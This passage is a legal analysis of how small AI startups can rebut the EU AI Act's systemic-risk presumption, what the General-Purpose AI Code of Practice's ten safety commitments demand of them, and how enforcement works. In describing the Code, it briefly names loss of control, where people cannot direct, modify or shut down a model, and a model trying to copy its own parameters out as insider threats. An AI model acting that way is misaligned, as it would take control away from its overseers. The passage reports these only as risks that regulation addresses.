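The Commission has also said little about enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but would not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

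Some secrecy is reasonable, because providers notify the Commission before training ends and a complete list could reveal a startup's unreleased model to its competitors. The Commission could avoid this by adding a model to the list only once it is on the market. It could still list models such as GPT-4, whose existence is already public.

The lack of a list causes problems for startups that build on other companies' models. If a startup can't estimate the compute used to train the original model, its fallback limit under the one-third rule depends on whether that model is in the upper tier. Without a list, the startup has to ask the developer or rely on outside estimates to find out, and it may not learn that the Commission has designated a model trained with a modest amount of compute.

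## How can a provider rebut the presumption of systemic risk?

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to convince the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk. If it succeeds, the model leaves the upper tier. Article 52 of the Act sets out the procedure in two short paragraphs, and the Commission's guidelines supply much of the remaining detail. The procedure got little public discussion beforehand because the April 2025 draft guidelines did not cover notification in detail, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

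### From filing to decision

The provider may present its arguments with its notification, which is due within two weeks. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments demonstrating that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The provider bears the burden of proof, so the Commission does not have to show that a startup's model is dangerous.

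If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends the provider a draft of its decision. The provider can see the file, apart from confidential material, and respond. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has a very similar procedure for online platforms that want to avoid "gatekeeper" status, which gives some idea of how long a decision might take. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, filed its arguments under the DMA on 3 July 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission rejected the arguments on 5 September (General Court, 2024). An AI startup might wait longer, because the DMA does set a deadline.

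### What happens to the duties

A provider that files arguments against the presumption must still meet the Article 55 duties while it waits for the European Commission's answer. The Commission applies these duties from the moment the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities.

An early filing can still help. The hypothetical startup with a plan for 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify by 15 March and starts pre-training on 1 April. If the Commission took about nine weeks, as it did with ByteDance, the answer would come in mid-May. The model would still be below the threshold, which it crosses only during reinforcement learning, after pre-training ends in June. But risk assessment has to start when pre-training does, so the startup would be unwise to put it off until the answer comes.

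If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. An openly licensed model should then regain the open-source exemption. Acceptance is not backdated, so a startup that ignored the duties while waiting for the decision could in principle still have been in breach during that time.

Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, a startup that spends six months making its model better at using tools may have to notify again. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also still designate the model under Annex XIII.

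If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains a systemic-risk model, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines provide for a second attempt. Only providers of models designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months. This gap is strange, since a model that crossed the compute threshold becomes outdated just as quickly as a designated one. Although the Act gives the startup no specific right to a new assessment, EU case law allows it to ask the Commission to reconsider a final decision when substantial new facts arise. The startup would also submit a separate notification for its next model and could present arguments again then.

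### How strong the case has to be

Under the DMA, a company must present arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The General Court held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" require arguments that do so "with a high degree of plausibility", and rejected ByteDance's claim that doubts or prima facie evidence should be enough. The court added that a company does not have to disprove the presumption once and for all.

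ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. On 15 October 2026, an Advocate General, who advises the court, endorsed the same standard and proposed dismissing the appeal (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). The opinion covers only part of the case and does not bind the judges, who appear not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

Article 52 of the AI Act contains the word "exceptionally" but not "manifestly", which the Commission added in its guidelines. A startup could therefore object that the guidelines set a stricter test than the Act does. The objection might not help much, because Article 52(2) requires the provider to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks, which is arguably harder than calling a presumption into question.

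The DMA also lets the Commission open a market investigation before deciding, if a company's arguments are good enough to challenge the presumption. The AI Act has no such stage, so a startup's filing has to support the final decision. The startup could argue that its filing should therefore be judged more leniently, but no court appears to have considered the point.

Verfassungsblog (2024) criticised the ByteDance judgment for limiting companies' rights of defence by reversing the burden of proof and requiring strong evidence. That criticism applies more strongly to a company with 40 employees. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that ByteDance had met the Commission four times before it notified.

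### What counts as evidence

The evidence should mainly concern what the model can do. The European Commission expects benchmark results, either achieved or forecast, and strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capabilities, such as:

- the architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the company selected and processed its data
- the training techniques
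- the types of input and output
- the tools the model will use and the length of text it can handle at once

A startup that has not yet trained its model has to rely on forecasts. In a scaling analysis, it trains several much smaller versions on the same mix of data, for example with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, then fits a curve to their scores and extends it to the planned size. Such curves are unreliable for any single task, and reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores well above them. A forecast that a model will be bad at hacking is therefore weaker evidence than a test of the finished model. A startup that takes an existing model over the threshold with extra training can provide stronger evidence because it can submit real test results.

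The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Its guidelines do not specify which models those are, which tests to use or how large the gap must be. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. Compute of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP barely counts against a startup, but at 6 × 10^25 FLOP the startup would need much stronger evidence from tests.

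Evidence does not have to be numerical. In the ByteDance case, the General Court held that the Commission cannot dismiss an argument merely because the company has not quantified it, as long as the argument relates directly to the presumption. By analogy, an AI startup could file a biologist's account of the mistakes its model makes in planning experiments.

A startup cannot rebut the presumption by showing that safety measures, such as refusals or filters, stop its model from answering dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The startup can use the same measures to meet its Article 55 duties.

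Filtering training data is a less clear case. If a company removes virology papers before training, the model may never learn the dangerous material. The removal is a safety measure, but it also affects what the model can do, and the Commission wants information about data curation. The startup would do best to present the removal as the reason for its model's poor virology scores. It should also test whether someone could restore the missing knowledge with a little fine-tuning, since the Commission is likely to ask.

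A small user base is unlikely to be enough to rebut the presumption. Article 52(2) refers to the model's own characteristics, and the number of customers is a feature of the provider's business that can change within weeks. Even a model with few users can endanger health or security.

User numbers may still be worth including as a supporting argument. ByteDance argued that its low EU turnover showed a limited impact on the market, and the Commission dismissed this as irrelevant. Wolters Kluwer reports that the court found the dismissal to be an error, although ByteDance still lost. The Commission may therefore have to consider an argument even if it could not win the case alone.

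### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The compute threshold has not changed since 2023, while the largest known training run now uses about 50 times that much compute. The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve. A startup whose model is just above the threshold therefore has an increasingly strong case that the model is not among the most advanced.

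The wording of Article 52(2) may not allow this argument. It lets the provider of a model that "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities argue that the model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement". On a strict reading, a startup could not use the procedure to deny that its model has such capabilities. It would have to accept that the model has them and explain why it still presents no systemic risks. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives this reading some support, because the recital presumes that a model above the threshold is a systemic-risk model, not just that it has high-impact capabilities.

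The Commission reads Article 52(2) less strictly. It reasons that systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present them. A provider can therefore rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. This is the better interpretation, because Article 51(2) only presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and a provider must have some way to contest a presumption. In the ByteDance case, the General Court rejected a reading of the DMA partly because it would have made one of that law's presumptions impossible to rebut.

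The word "exceptionally" is harder to reconcile with a moving frontier. If hundreds of models exceed the threshold within a few years, most of them will trail the leaders, and an argument meant for exceptions will apply to most models above the threshold. The Commission could reply that the word determines how strong each case must be, without limiting how many can succeed. That would match how the court interpreted the same word in the DMA.

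A startup still shouldn't rely on the argument that the threshold is old. That argument is an objection to the rule itself, which the Commission can change by delegated act, and it applies equally to every model of the same size. The filing has to show that this particular model is weak, and preferably explain why.

Timing can also work against the startup. The Commission compares the model with the frontier at the time of notification, which may be months before release. A model that will look ordinary at release may look fairly strong against the leading models at notification. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the startup has no procedure for trying again a year later, when its model has fallen further behind the frontier.

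Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. This uncertainty puts the provider at a disadvantage when it bears the burden of proof, because it has to prove the absence of a risk that the law defines only loosely.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a startup in Tallinn trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of the training data is multilingual text from courts, public administration and news. The model can draft, summarise and answer questions, so it is general-purpose. It also translates between smaller EU languages better than any other model.

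Suppose a startup in Leuven trains a model for drug researchers with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Biology and chemistry texts make up a large share of the training data, and the model is mediocre at most other tasks. The scores below are also invented.

| Test | Leading models | Tallinn | Leuven |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 90% | 70% | 68% |
| Translation between smaller EU languages | 84% | 89% | 55% |
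| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 75% | 8% | 15% |
| Working unsupervised for several hours | 70% | 6% | 12% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60% | 14% | 57% |

The Tallinn startup has a good case. Its model is far behind the leading models on every test related to serious harm. The Commission could argue that the model has at least one frontier capability because it beats the leading models at translation. But the narrow wording of Article 52(2) helps the startup, because better translations of Estonian court rulings do not plausibly lead to large-scale harm. The outcome would probably depend on the quality of the tests. The Commission would want to know whether the testers gave the model suitable tools and several attempts, and whether cheap fine-tuning would raise its scores.

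The Leuven model's mean score is 41%, close to the Tallinn model's 37% and far below the leaders' 76%. The Leuven startup should be able to rebut the presumption if "capabilities" means a model's overall level, but not if one capability is enough, because its virology score is within three points of the best. The Act leaves the same question open for designation, but there the Commission has to justify the designation. In a rebuttal the provider bears the burden of proof, so the uncertainty counts against it.

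The wording of Article 52(2) also favours a refusal for the Leuven model, because the provider has to show that the model presents no systemic risks, and expert help with virology could contribute to one of the worst such risks. The startup could not rely on selling only to vetted laboratories, because that is a safety measure. Even if the Commission accepted the argument about average scores, it could designate the model under Annex XIII soon afterwards.

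### Rebuttals so far

As of early December 2026, no rebuttal under Article 52(2), accepted or refused, is publicly known. Providers may have filed some privately. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish these decisions, and without a published list of systemic-risk models, outsiders have little information about them.

Companies have had some success with rebuttals under the DMA. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser in 2023 without a market investigation. Every service that went through such an investigation also avoided designation, including Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing and Edge, according to Wolters Kluwer. These cases were about market position, so they show that the Commission is willing to accept a rebuttal, but they don't show which arguments it would accept for an AI model.

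If the Commission published a decision accepting a rebuttal under the AI Act, startups could see which tests it trusts and how large a gap it considers sufficient. That decision would not guarantee the same result for the next company. In the ByteDance case, the General Court confirmed that the Commission must assess each case individually and is not bound by its earlier decisions on other companies.

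### Challenging a refusal in court

A provider can use Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU to ask the General Court to annul a refusal, normally within two months. The judges can check whether the Commission applied the right test, heard the provider, gave adequate reasons and got the facts right. On complex technical questions, EU courts usually leave the Commission some discretion and intervene only if it made a clear error, so a startup would find it hard to win a dispute about how to interpret a benchmark.

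The startup probably could not make up for a weak filing in court. Wolters Kluwer reports that, under the ByteDance judgment, a company cannot show the judges rebuttal evidence that it never gave the Commission. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the startup could use a test result in court only if it had included it in its filing or in its answer to the draft decision.

Meta has shown that a challenge can succeed. The Commission had rejected its arguments about changes to its Marketplace service, according to the law firm De Bandt. On 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled the gatekeeper decision for Marketplace, as reported in Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026). Lawful Legal's *When Designation Meets Due Process* attributes the annulment to the Commission's reasoning, which noted the changes without properly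 addressing them. A startup might have a similar complaint if the Commission relied on its compute figure and did not address its benchmark results.

Court cases are slow compared with the life of an AI model. Meta waited two years and nine months from the Commission's decision to the judgment. ByteDance got an expedited procedure and a judgment eight months after filing its case, but the court refused to suspend the Commission's decision in the meantime. A small company might have a better claim to a suspension, because EU judges can treat financial harm as irreparable if the company proves that the harm threatens its survival.

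Winning in court would also achieve less for a model provider than it did for Meta. A gatekeeper's duties depend on the Commission's designation, so they end if the court annuls it. A model above 10^25 FLOP is in the upper tier because the Act itself presumes systemic risk, so annulling the Commission's refusal to accept a rebuttal would probably leave that presumption in place until the Commission decided again.

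Competitors may try to challenge the acceptance of a provider's rebuttal, but they normally have to show that the decision concerns them individually. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) reports that this was among the issues in a case about web browsers brought by the Norwegian company Opera, on which the General Court ruled in September 2026.

### What a filing demands of a small company

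Two weeks is too short to prepare a rebuttal from scratch. A startup would have to begin while planning the training run, starting with the small trial models for its scaling analysis. It would also need people who can test for dangerous capabilities, and some of that expertise, such as virology, is rare outside specialist organisations. A lawyer would then have to connect the results to the wording of Article 52(2).

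The startup has to do much of this work anyway, because the Article 55 duties apply while the Commission decides, and they include evaluating the model for dangerous capabilities. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first information requests show that it expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk. The extra work is mainly comparing the model with the leading ones and making the legal argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company also has to watch for changes that would require a new notification.

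A startup just above the threshold can avoid the presumption by training on slightly less data. The Tallinn startup would have to cut its training by almost a quarter, so a rebuttal is more likely to be worth the effort.

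## What does the Code of Practice expect of a small company?

A startup with a systemic-risk model has to show the AI Office that it meets its duties. The main way to do this is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover duties that every provider of a general-purpose AI model has under Article 53. The third, on safety and security, covers the Article 55 duties and is by far the longest.

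### What signing does

To sign the Code, a senior executive completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. A company can sign or withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission (2025). A signatory may rely on the Code to show compliance, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company keeps its commitments.

The Code's safety chapter states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Code, unlike harmonised standards (technical standards listed in the EU's Official Journal), gives companies that follow it no legal presumption of conformity. A startup could in principle keep every commitment in the Code and still breach Article 55, although the AI Office would probably be reluctant to pursue a company that had followed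 a document the Office had endorsed.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has to demonstrate compliance some other way, such as a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that such a company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. A small company that doesn't sign in order to save effort would still have to study the Code and explain where its own measures differ, so it probably wouldn't save much.

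Companies can leave out a chapter when they sign the code, but signing then brings them no benefits for the duties that chapter covers. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and doesn't intend to develop one may still sign the safety chapter, if it specifies which of its models it will apply the chapter to. A startup might do this to reassure large customers, but it would take on a lot of work that the law does not require.

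In 2025 the AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they could not implement everything at once, and gave cybersecurity as an example. It made this promise because the Code was new, so a startup that signs in 2027 will have a weaker claim to the same treatment. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign the new version.

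### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. Seven are large American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. The Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the safety chapter. xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

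The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026. By September, eight of them were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures on its page.

Only five of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP have signed the safety chapter: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the smaller signatories have no model on that list, so the transparency and copyright chapters matter more to them.

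Those two chapters are manageable for a small team. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes a standard form for documenting a model, which the company keeps for ten years. The company must also give businesses that build on the model the documentation they need within 14 days of a request. The copyright chapter requires signatories to obey robots.txt files, which specify what web crawlers may collect, and to avoid paywalled content and known piracy sites. Signatories must also try to prevent infringing outputs and give rightsholders a way to complain.

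The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) leaves the extra documentation for systemic-risk models to the safety chapter, so a startup with such a model needs to follow both chapters.

### The ten safety commitments

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The hypothetical startup with a planned total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP shows how they fit together. It notifies the Commission on 15 March, starts pre-training on 1 April and, we assume, releases its model on 1 September.

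The company must first write a safety and security framework (Commitment 1) describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying, by 12 April. In the framework, the company must specify when it will run quick tests during training, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it needs at each level of risk. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next risk level.

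The startup then identifies the systemic risks its model could pose (Commitment 2). It considers every type of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Whatever it finds, it must also assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model could make easier
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
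- large-scale cyberattacks that the model could help someone carry out
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

For each risk, the startup writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be (Commitment 3). The estimate can be as simple as a rating of "moderate" or "critical", but the tests must be state of the art. Testers have to bring out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, for example by giving it tools or fine-tuning it. They should have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years' work in the field. The startup continues monitoring after release.

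Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4). For the four specified risks, it must define measurable capability levels in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. It may have to delay the release, restrict it, or withdraw a model already on sale. Any of these steps is harder for a startup whose next funding round depends on one model than for a laboratory with several products.

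The safeguards must hold up against people who try to get round them (Commitment 5). They can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. A startup that publishes its model's parameters has fewer options, because it can't control what others do with their copies.

The company must also protect the model from theft (Commitment 6). The Code doesn't set a numbered security level. The company defines its own security goal, which must cover insiders and outside criminals. The Code defines the outside attacker as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and the model itself, if it tries to copy its parameters out.

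An appendix to the chapter lists the security measures, such as a register of every copy of the parameters, encryption, background checks and intrusion detection on all devices. A startup can replace some of these with alternatives that achieve the same objective, for instance if it trains on rented chips in someone else's data centre. It can also introduce the measures in stages as its model becomes more capable.

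Before release, the startup sends the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7). The report describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and justifies the decision to proceed. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. The company must also decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk and give those people enough resources (Commitment 8).

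If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company reports it (Commitment 9) and keeps the records for at least five years. It also keeps technical documentation for at least ten years after release and publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (Commitment 10).

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
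| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approving it |
| Review the framework | At least every 12 months after release |
| Submit the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Update the Model Report | Every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions, and after material changes |
| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
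| Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters | Five days |
| Report a death | Ten days |
| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| Update an incident report | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

The incident deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and they also apply if it has good reason to suspect this. None of the deadlines in the table is longer for a small company. A five-day deadline can be hard to meet for a startup with one security engineer, though the first report can leave out information the company doesn't yet have.

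### What the Code reduces for small companies

The safety chapter has two recitals on proportionality. Under recital (c), the detail in a company's documentation "should be proportionate to the systemic risks". The recital does not mention company size, so it does not let a startup with a dangerous model provide less detail.

Recital (h) of the Code states that "simplified ways of compliance for SMEs and SMCs, including startups, should be possible". SMCs are small mid-caps, which recital 109 of the Act does not cover. Their inclusion in the Code means that a laboratory with 400 staff can use its concessions if it meets the financial limits.

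The recital adds that small companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but none of the ten commitments contains such an exemption. A startup that wants one would have to ask the AI Office and should assume that it has to report until it gets an answer.

| Provision | What an SME or small mid-cap gets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment 7, Model Report | Less detail where size and capacity require it | Reduced |
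| Measure 8.1, oversight of risk | One board member can be mainly responsible, instead of a committee | Reduced |
| Measure 8.1, support and monitoring | At least one executive with this task, with no stated ban on also running research | Reduced |
| Measure 8.1, assurance | Periodic checks by the board, instead of an internal audit function | Reduced |
| Measure 3.5, monitoring after release | May ask the AI Office for help | Advice or resources only |
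| Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators | May ask the AI Office for help | Advice or resources only |

Being allowed to give less detail in the Model Report probably helps a small team most, but the company may cut detail only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". It still has to cover every topic, and the chapter requires companies to interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A startup could reasonably shorten its account of how it reached its decision or how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. It would have more trouble justifying a brief description of its tests for biological weapons risk, because the AI Office needs those results to judge whether the release was safe.

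The two provisions on help from the AI Office don't exempt a small company from any work. The company "may contact" the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources", though the Code does not specify what kind. Computing time or help finding an evaluator could save a startup a lot of money, but the AI Office is not obliged to offer either.

Some of the Code's general rules can also be harder on small companies. For example, a company without enough security expertise of its own must get regular outside reviews, while a large laboratory can employ a security team instead.

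### Who is responsible in a company of 40 people

Commitment 8 has the most detailed concessions. A large company can satisfy Measure 8.1 by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and appointing an executive, such as a chief risk officer, to support and monitor the work. That executive must not also run research or product development. The company also needs someone to provide assurance, backed by an internal audit function.

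In a startup of 40 people, one non-executive director could oversee risk management, and the chief operating officer could support and monitor it. The board could provide assurance by checking the framework once a year. As in a large company, the executives who run research or products would be responsible for managing the risks those activities create.

The Code is less clear on whether the same person could run research and monitor its risks. The rule separating the two roles appears in the version for large companies but not in the sentence for small ones. Read literally, that sentence could allow a head of research to do both jobs.

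The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a method for such questions. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for companies. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, and applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means that a measure should not impose more than its aim requires, and *effet utile* means reading a rule so that it achieves its purpose.

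For the 40-person startup, proportionality supports using one director instead of a committee, but *effet utile* makes it hard to defend a monitor who checks their own research. The better reading is therefore that a small company may combine the jobs only if it has nobody else suitable, and that the board should then look more closely at the results. The people doing these jobs must have resources appropriate to the systemic risks, and Measure 8.2 has no lower standard for small firms.

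### Finding outside evaluators

A company must normally have independent outside evaluators test its model before release, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, and the company must give them enough access, information and time. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

A company can go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint anyone, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Companies of any size can use this exception. It doesn't mention price, so a startup that found qualified evaluators but couldn't afford them would have a weak case for using it.

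The call and the tests together take at least 40 business days, or eight weeks. To release its model on 1 September, the startup would have to open the call by early July, and it would need extra time to negotiate contracts and set up access.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal at a workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Clear criteria would help a startup that has never hired an evaluator. But they could also leave it with fewer to choose from, particularly if the best-qualified evaluators prefer long contracts with large laboratories.

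After release, the company must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may do this by publishing the parameters.

### Relief that depends on the model

Several of the Code's largest concessions are open to companies of any size. The main one is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

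The company then has to show three things. First, the company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

It makes this comparison separately for each risk. The invented Leuven startup's biology model scored 15% on exploiting software flaws and 57% on troubleshooting virology experiments. If a suitable reference model scored 20% and 30% on the same tests, the Leuven model could count as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The startup could then skip the outside evaluators for cyberattacks but would still need them for biology.

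A company whose model is similarly safe for every identified risk also does not have to update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or meet the full requirements.

This concession favours established developers. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own earlier models, but a startup training its first large model may have no suitable predecessor. It could use another company's open model instead if it has enough information about that model for a full assessment. The parameters alone may not be enough if the developer has said little about the training or safeguards.

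The exemption from Commitment 6, which covers security, is easier for a startup to use. A company doesn't have to meet the commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since there would be little point in stealing the weaker model. Chinese companies have released very capable open models, so many startups just above the compute threshold could qualify.

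The Code doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths, so the Leuven startup would be unwise to claim the exemption based on its model's average score. Article 55 of the Act contains no such exemption. It requires an adequate level of security, and a company could argue that very little security is adequate when a better model is already available for free.

The security commitment also ends when the company publishes the model's parameters. A startup planning an open release has to protect its model only until then, but before publishing it must conclude that the release is acceptably safe.

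### How the size provisions changed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was open for comments until 28 November 2024. In its response, the trade association ACT (2024) asked the drafters to define proportionality measures for SMEs and to provide templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. The final Code's Transparency chapter has a documentation template, but its safety chapter has no template for risk assessment.

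The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had 21 commitments, with key performance indicators to show whether a company was keeping them. For systemic-risk models, these indicators were to "reflect differences in size and capacity of providers, where appropriate". The drafters also wrote that they might need a more detailed system of tiers if the rules turned out to cover many providers.

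In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and the sentence about size. It kept a general principle promising simplified compliance for SMEs and startups "with fewer financial resources than those at the frontier of AI development". The drafters thought that their assumption of a small number of providers "seems to be confirmed", and they no longer mentioned the possible tiers.

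The final version cut the safety commitments from 16 to 10 and extended the concessions to small mid-caps. It also dropped the comparison with companies at the frontier, which matters for well-funded startups. A laboratory with 200 employees and a billion euros in the bank can qualify as an SME if its turnover is low and it doesn't have to add an investor's figures to its own.

The security requirement became less specific. The third draft required protection at level SL3 or higher on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The final text describes an attacker and lets the company set its own security goal. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the drafters also removed detail about the framework and relied more on general principles. This gives a small company more freedom, but the company has to work out what would satisfy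 the AI Office and may have to pay a lawyer to help.

The second draft of the Code explicitly encouraged companies other than SMEs to share their evaluations, but the third draft did not, according to *EU AI Act*, comments by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The change probably made compliance more expensive for small companies, which could have reused those tests. The final chapter recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure but does not require it.

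### What compliance might cost

The Code gives no estimate of cost or headcount, and neither the Commission nor the drafters appear to have published one for a small company. At the guide figure of 20 business days per risk, testing for the four specified risks one after another would take 80 business days, or 16 weeks. If the hypothetical startup finishes training at the end of June, it has nine weeks before its planned release. It would therefore have to run some tests in parallel, although it could design them while the model was still training.

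Suppose the startup needs eight full-time people for evaluation, security and documentation, at $150,000 each. That comes to $1.2 million a year, before paying outside evaluators or buying computing time. Eight people are a fifth of its 40 staff, and $1.2 million is about 17% of the $7 million that Erben and colleagues cite for a training run at the threshold.

At the same price per FLOP, a training run 50 times as large would cost a bigger laboratory $350 million. If that laboratory spent $6 million on compliance, five times as much as the startup, it would be spending less than 2% of its training cost. These figures are invented, but compliance is likely to be a smaller share of training cost for larger developers in practice too, because a company of any size has to build its first virology test or incident reporting system.

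The main objection to applying the safety chapter to small companies is that they have less capacity to comply with it. *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability* (2025), a review of the AI Act as a whole, finds significant asymmetries between technologically advanced providers and organisations with less capacity, such as SMEs and public authorities. A large laboratory can also spread the cost of its tests over many models, while a startup may release only one a year.

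The argument against lower standards for small companies is that having fewer employees doesn't reduce the risk from a company's models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous from a company of 40 people as from one of 4,000. A small company may be easier to steal from. Lower standards would also give a careless developer a reason to stay small, or to train its riskiest models in a separate startup.

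The reply is convincing on safety standards, and the Code mostly follows it. A startup with a fairly weak model can avoid the security commitment and perhaps the outside evaluators, while one with a dangerous model can write a shorter report and use a simpler management structure. But the reply doesn't justify making each startup pay to develop the same tests from scratch. Shared tests would reduce the cost without lowering the standard, and would make results easier for the AI Office to compare. GovAI finds that providers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

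## How are the rules enforced, and what could a breach cost a startup?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, test their models, order changes, take a model off the market and impose fines. It can evaluate a model before or after its release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers apply to companies of any size.

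### From questions to a market ban

The mildest step is a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. The Commission can ask for the documentation that providers must keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, so a startup could be fined for a careless reply even if its model complies with the rules.

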